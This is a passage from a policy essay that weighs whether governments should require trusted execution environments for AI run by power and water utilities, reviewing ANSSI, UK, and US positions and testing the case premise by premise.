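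ANSSI nevertheless advises customers to enable confidential virtual machines wherever available. Even without attestation, they make some attacks harder, such as side-channel attacks by other tenants and direct reading of memory by an administrator. A customer who trusts the host and worries only about other tenants can check the system logs to confirm that the protection is on.

Protecting against attacks from the host takes much more work. ANSSI considers three steps imperative in this case: attesting everything in the trusted computing base, including the provider's firmware; releasing secrets only after attestation succeeds; and installing fixes for the latest known attacks. It also says the customer's software must be hardened against the host, since ordinary operating systems are designed to trust the hardware. For example, a network card driver may accept whatever message length the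 card reports. In a confidential virtual machine, a malicious host can imitate the card and report a false length to make the driver overwrite other data. Researchers have also changed what programs do by sending them unexpected interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something else.

ANSSI says the first of these steps is "impossible to perform on current cloud offerings" for confidential virtual machines, though customers with enough expertise could do it on dedicated servers. If a law meant to make rented virtual machines safer had copied ANSSI's advice word for word in October 2025, it would therefore have ruled them out.

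If the grid operator removes the provider's management software from its virtual machine, it may lose the remote console and automatic set-up that its staff rely on. It then has to build its own tools, which ANSSI describes as error-prone, or buy a product whose workings it cannot check. ANSSI advises customers to adopt the technology only where they expect the security benefits to exceed the development costs. It still advises switching the protection on by default, which is consistent because doing so takes little work and most of the development costs come from attestation and hardening.

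ANSSI wants providers to open up their firmware, supply tools for building and maintaining protected software, and support security evaluations of their products. It also wants them to adopt common protocols so that customers can combine attestation and key-release services from different suppliers.

ANSSI gave RA-TLS as an example of such a protocol a few months before Sardar and colleagues published their diversion attack on it. Guidance can change quickly after such a discovery, but a regulation that required RA-TLS by name would have forced companies to keep using it until lawmakers changed the text.

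### Britain's call for information

In early 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked companies and researchers how to secure AI infrastructure, but did not propose a law. The call for information covered AI infrastructure in general rather than AI in power or water supply, and its research areas included trusted computing, verifiable confidential computing, controls on the use of models and defences against misleading inputs.

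The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include companies that make and sell the technology and would benefit from its wider use, replied on 27 February. It describes the protections that cloud customers currently rely on, such as contracts and certificates, as "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". It recommends a layered defence centred on confidential computing and attested key release, but does not ask the government to make TEEs compulsory.

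The consortium proposes using TEEs for digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to control copying. This would shift power from the utility to its software supplier, because the supplier would control the key to the model. The supplier's weights would be protected from theft by the utility as well as by the cloud provider. But a control room could lose its forecast after a restart if the supplier's key service failed or the two companies had a billing dispute.

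The consortium also wants research on a common format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. This would help operators that use hardware from several manufacturers and now have to handle different fields, certificates and version numbers. The consortium recommends encryption that resists quantum computers, because a spy could record messages today and decrypt them later. According to gematik's white paper, the protocol for the VAU's inner channel already provides such encryption.

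The consortium acknowledges in its reply that isolation does not stop poisoned data, model extraction or the manipulation of an AI agent's stored memory. To protect agents, it recommends restricting what they can do and giving each one an identity tied to its attested code.

The consortium is less careful about attestation. It writes that successful attestation "proves the hardware and software stack are unmodified", without mentioning that researchers had forged attestation reports four months earlier. It also says that Confidential Containers gives stronger assurance than a general-purpose confidential virtual machine because it restricts the virtual machine to prescribed programs. But Yang and colleagues pointed out that the project's measurements leave out the containers' contents. A government that relied on the consortium's description could easily require a valid report without requiring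 a check of the application.

### American purchasing rules and chips that report their location

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 financial year, the annual law that sets US defence policy, instructs the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover both physical and cyber security and become part of the rules for contractors, including those that host AI for the department. The section leaves the choice of specific controls to the framework, so the Pentagon could require TEEs for some systems without a new law. This would affect a civilian utility only indirectly, for example if its cloud provider introduced the same protection for all its customers.

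Other American proposals use similar hardware features for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. The aim is to detect chips smuggled to countries such as China.

One method would use a key inside the chip, much as attestation does. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time t limits how far away the chip can be:

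distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A slow connection makes the chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer unless someone has extracted its key and answers from elsewhere.

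This could show that a chip is in Europe rather than China, but not which building it is in, so it would not protect the grid operator from a diversion attack within the same city.

Researchers have also proposed that AI chips keep signed records of their work, so that governments could check whether a company or country was observing limits on training powerful models. Such rules would oversee AI development, but would not require a utility to protect its forecasts from a cloud administrator. Both uses would depend on a signing key that nobody can take out of the chip.

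## Should the technology be required? The argument premise by premise

No existing law requires a utility to run its AI in a TEE, so a government that wanted such a rule would have to justify it. The strongest argument for one has five premises:

1. AI for essential services will run on machines whose operators or software the service cannot fully trust.
2. TEEs with attestation reduce that risk materially.
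3. No cheaper control does the same.
4. The gain exceeds the cost in money, reliability and dependence on a few vendors.
5. Operators will not adopt the technology sufficiently on their own.

The argument depends on all five premises. If a cheaper control worked equally well, for instance, a law should require that control or let operators choose. Supporters have mostly defended individual premises, usually to recommend TEEs rather than to call for a law requiring them. Several of these supporters sell TEE products.

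### Machines the service cannot fully trust

Anand Kashyap defends the first premise in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network. He runs Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing. He argues that any administrator of an ordinary server, or anyone with an administrator's stolen password, can read what an AI model is processing. He is writing about US government agencies, but the same applies to the grid operator's cloud provider.

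Utilities could avoid the problem by keeping AI on their own machines. American grid operators already keep their control systems on site because of NERC's standards, and the load forecast is small enough to run there too. Some organisations have moved work from a public cloud back to their own premises. In a 2024 survey of government technology buyers by the market researcher IDC, 34% had done so within a year (cited in Bues, 2025, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*).

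Kashyap replies that a utility's own building has administrators too, and that an air gap does not stop someone who can log in at the console. That is true, but a utility can vet and supervise its own staff far more closely than a provider's, so the premise is strongest for rented servers. It will probably apply most often to large language models, because few small utilities will buy the hardware to run one.

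### Imperfect protection can still raise the attacker's cost

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* states the second premise in a strong form, that TEEs protect data and code even if an attacker has compromised the underlying operating system. Experts on AI security also value the technology. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 workshop participants to score 68 possible projects, and developing confidential computing ready for everyday use came fourth in importance. The participants agreed about it more closely than about most of the other projects, but they were thinking mainly of the most capable AI models, not of utilities.

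The obvious objection is the record of successful attacks. Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* counts 58 tracked flaws in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP up to mid-2024, and 81% of them let the host attack the protected virtual machine, the main thing these products are meant to prevent. The Fabricked attack also forged an attestation report on an AMD server using only software, which contradicts Kashyap's claim that nobody can do this.

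The best reply is that a control can be worth having even if some attackers can defeat it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) makes this case for chips that would help governments enforce limits on AI. The chips have to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and if a state tampers with its chips, inspectors should be able to find evidence of it.

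The number of people an attack requires matters more here than the price of the equipment. Suppose a provider has 20 administrators who control the host and 20 technicians who can open the racks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning dishonest in a given year. On an ordinary server, any one of the administrators could change the forecast, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is

1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2%

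On a fully patched server with a TEE, only a physical attack such as DDRop still works, and it needs both a dishonest administrator and a dishonest technician. The chance of having both is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%, so the risk falls by a factor of 50, and the two would still have to find each other. But a new software flaw would bring the risk back to 2%, and the calculation does not apply to a state that recruits both people or to a provider that orders the attack itself.

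A second paper by Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar view. It rates TEE attestation as adequate against a moderately capable company that runs a model dishonestly, but only partly effective against a state that does so. These ratings are rough, since the paper does not rate the technology as adequate against a less capable company, even though such a company should be easier to stop.

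### Guarded rooms and cheaper checks

The Confidential Computing Consortium tells governments that protecting AI requires moving beyond perimeter controls, such as firewalls and locked doors, to attested TEEs. The main alternative is a dedicated server in a guarded room, which ANSSI already recommends to customers who fear their provider. Other controls are cheaper still, but each solves only part of the problem.

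| Control | Does it keep data from the provider's staff? | Does it reveal a changed forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE with strict attestation on a rented server | Mostly, apart from side channels and physical attacks | If someone changed the program before launch |
| Utility's own server in a guarded room | Yes, because they have no access | No, unless staff check it separately |
| Repeating the forecast on site | No | Yes |
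| Fixed limits in the equipment's controller | No | No, but they limit the damage |

Guards and locks can also protect a server that has a TEE. In the April paper, Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but points out that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Kashyap's point about insiders also applies to the guarded room, where the utility's own administrator could read the model's memory. A TEE would prevent that if someone else controlled the key broker. But a small utility may not have a second qualified person, in which case the same administrator would run both the server and the key broker.

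The third premise therefore holds for secrecy on rented servers, because no cheap control stops the provider's administrators from reading data while their computers process it. It does not hold for the accuracy of the load forecast, which the operator can check cheaply by repeating the calculation on site.

### Money, skills and dependence on vendors

The industry's case for the fourth premise rests largely on opinion. The Confidential Computing Consortium paid for an IDC survey of 600 IT managers, which Bues presents as evidence that the technology is a "strategic imperative". Only 21.3% of the managers named slower performance as a challenge, while 74.7% named a lack of skilled staff and 68.2% named differences between cloud providers that make it hard to switch. The survey covers managers' concerns but does not measure whether the technology's benefits exceed its costs.

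Gekker and colleagues appear to offer evidence against the premise, because confidential computing has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects in their detailed table, at 0.02. They calculated the score as

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Suppose a project has an importance of 40 and an effort of 10. If nobody else is working on it, it scores 4. If 199 similar projects exist, it scores 0.02. A low score can therefore mean that many people are already working on the problem. The score measures the value of starting one more project, so it is weak evidence about the value of requiring utilities to use the results.

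The shortage of skills is a more serious objection. CENSUS's *Operationalizing Confidential Computing* lists six layers of proof that a verifier has to interpret, and says this requires knowledge of cryptography, platform security and day-to-day operations. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* adds that critical infrastructure operators struggle to find talent, use nonstandard hardware and have no agreed set of safety controls for AI. IDC surveyed organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, so a water company with 30 would probably find attestation even harder than the survey suggests.

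Small utilities could share a verification service. If 40 utilities split the cost of four specialists at $160,000 each, each utility would pay $16,000, compared with $80,000 for its own half-time specialist. But if the service failed, it could prevent all 40 from restarting their models, and anyone who corrupted its list of approved software could attack all of them. Each utility would still need a fallback that does not depend on the service.

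A mandate would also strengthen the few companies that make suitable chips. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) regards their control of the root keys as the hardest part of the technology to accept. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the essay rejects TEEs altogether ("kill it with fire"), after decades of watching companies use them to enforce copy protection and protect their business models against users.

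Gloria Z expects open chip designs to reduce this dependence, much as rival companies came to share the Linux kernel. That may happen eventually, but a mandate in the next few years would mostly mean buying from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. A law could at least require suppliers to let utilities choose their own verifier and keep their own keys.

### When a label replaces the check

A mandate could also make some systems less safe by giving managers false confidence. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations can treat security audits as a box-checking exercise, improving their scores without improving their defences. Gloria Z expects attackers to look first for careless verification, such as software that checks a signature but never compares the hash.

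For example, a utility that copied NIST's sample key-release policy could truthfully report that its model ran in an attested TEE, even though nothing had checked the forecasting program. If managers then dropped the on-site check because the system was "certified", the forecast would be less safe than before.

*What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* advises organisations to encrypt their most sensitive data separately, so that a broken TEE does not expose everything. But separate encryption protects only data the model is not using.

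### Would operators adopt it anyway?

The industry's own figures cast doubt on the fifth premise. In the IDC survey, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production, 57% were testing it and 19% planned to deploy it within two years. Cyberus Technology cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that confidential computing will protect 75% of work on untrusted infrastructure by 2029. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and Meta already use TEEs for private AI services, and thinks commercial demand will achieve more than government pressure.

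These figures probably overstate how many utilities would follow. Everyone in the survey worked with confidential or regulated data every week, and a trial does not protect a working service. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* reports that production use is highest in finance, at 37%, followed by health care at 29% and government at 21%. Bues says that DORA, the EU's financial rules, is driving adoption, so regulation may partly explain finance's lead. Gekker and colleagues note that cost, integration and a lack of organisational capacity can delay the use of security measures that already exist.

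A stronger reason to expect too little protection is that a utility does not bear the whole cost of a power cut. Suppose a protection costs $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million blackout from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents an average of $400,000 in damage a year. If the utility pays for only a tenth of the damage, it saves an average of $40,000 a year and has no financial reason to buy the protection. The numbers are invented, but the same is true whenever customers suffer enough of the harm that the utility's own savings are less than the price of the protection. This reasoning justifies requiring some protection, though not necessarily a TEE.

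### How soon could utilities comply?

Ansari's two papers give different timelines. In the April paper, Ansari writes that using TEEs to prove what an AI system is doing still "requires R&D", while basic remote attestation could be ready in the near term. In the September paper, Ansari classifies TEE attestation for running models as "near-term" and considers a mandate feasible within two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029.

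The April rating depends on the outdated assumption that protected GPUs cannot work together. NVIDIA had already introduced an eight-GPU mode, which is enough for many language models a utility might use. The limit still matters for training the largest models on thousands of chips, which is Ansari's main concern in that paper. The paper also reserves the "requires R&D" rating for ideas without working prototypes, but the PAL\*M prototype already existed.

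For the September paper, Ansari examined May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. None of the companies let customers of their ready-made AI services check that a model was running in a TEE, which Ansari attributes to product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari left out OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure because he considered that service too similar to OpenAI's own. The review may therefore have missed some progress, since Gekker and colleagues describe Microsoft and OpenAI as working on confidential computing for Azure.

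How soon a utility could comply therefore depends on how it obtains its AI. The grid operator rents servers and installs its own software, so it can use a confidential virtual machine today. A water company that buys a ready-made AI service has to wait for its supplier. Neither could comply with a rule as strict as ANSSI's advice until providers publish their firmware.

### Three systems, three answers

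The AI office assistant at a water company drafts letters and summarises maintenance reports. It probably runs on a supplier's servers, so the first premise holds, but an error in a letter rarely affects the water supply. The company could keep plans of its treatment plants out of the assistant and choose a supplier with confidential computing when one becomes available. Requiring attestation now might force a small company to give up a useful tool. If the assistant needed those plans, the case for protection would be much stronger.

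The case for requiring a TEE is strongest for the grid operator's system, because its provider's staff could learn where the grid is weak and the operator cannot prevent this with an on-site calculation. A TEE would help protect the grid data and the model weights, but protecting the control room's prompts would also require a tokeniser that resists TDXRay. A law that required only the TEE would leave out the on-site check, which protects the forecast more cheaply and reliably than a TEE does.

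The case for requiring a TEE is weakest for a model that sets chlorine doses, even though that model could do the most direct harm. The model can run at the plant, many industrial controllers have no TEE, and a strict rule might stop the model whenever attestation failed. Fixed dose limits and manual control cost less and protect people even when the approved model makes a mistake.

### Four possible rules

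Governments could write the requirement in at least four ways, and some depend on much less of the argument than others.

| Rule | Premises it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A TEE everywhere | All five, for every AI system | Forces costly changes on plants that gain little |
| A TEE only on shared infrastructure | All five, but only for servers shared with other customers | Operators may switch the TEE on without checking attestation |
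| Attestation evidence joined to physical controls | All five, but TEEs need only stop attacks that guards and locks cannot | Costs more and needs skilled inspectors |
| A duty to achieve an outcome, with no named technology | The first and fifth, and that some form of protection is worth its cost | Regulators must be able to test the outcome |

A rule requiring TEEs everywhere fails on the third and fourth premises, as the chlorine model shows. Limiting the rule to shared infrastructure removes that problem and covers the servers where the first premise is strongest. But an operator could avoid the rule by moving to a dedicated server that the provider's administrators still control. The rule should therefore depend on who controls the host, not on whether other customers share it.

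Combining attestation with physical controls gives the best protection on a rented server. The operator would have to compare every measurement, accept only listed machines and obtain evidence that the provider guards the building and inspects its hardware. Germany's health network already combines attestation with audits, but it has a national body to approve the software. Most power and water companies have no such body.

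An outcome-based duty could require that no single employee of a supplier can read the grid's sensitive data, or change a forecast without the control room noticing. It would not depend on the second or third premise, because an operator could use a TEE, its own guarded server or another method that worked. It would also hold up better than a law that named a particular product if someone discovered a new attack. But a small utility might not know how to comply, and a regulator might accept a well-written policy document instead of a working defence.

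The most defensible choice is an outcome-based duty with a published list of methods that satisfy it. For sensitive data on a rented server, the list could include strict attestation combined with physical controls. For the forecast's accuracy, it could include an independent calculation on site. Small utilities could follow the list, while larger ones could propose another method and show that it works. An inspector could check compliance by having someone change one file in a test copy of the forecasting program and seeing whether the control room detects the change before using the result.
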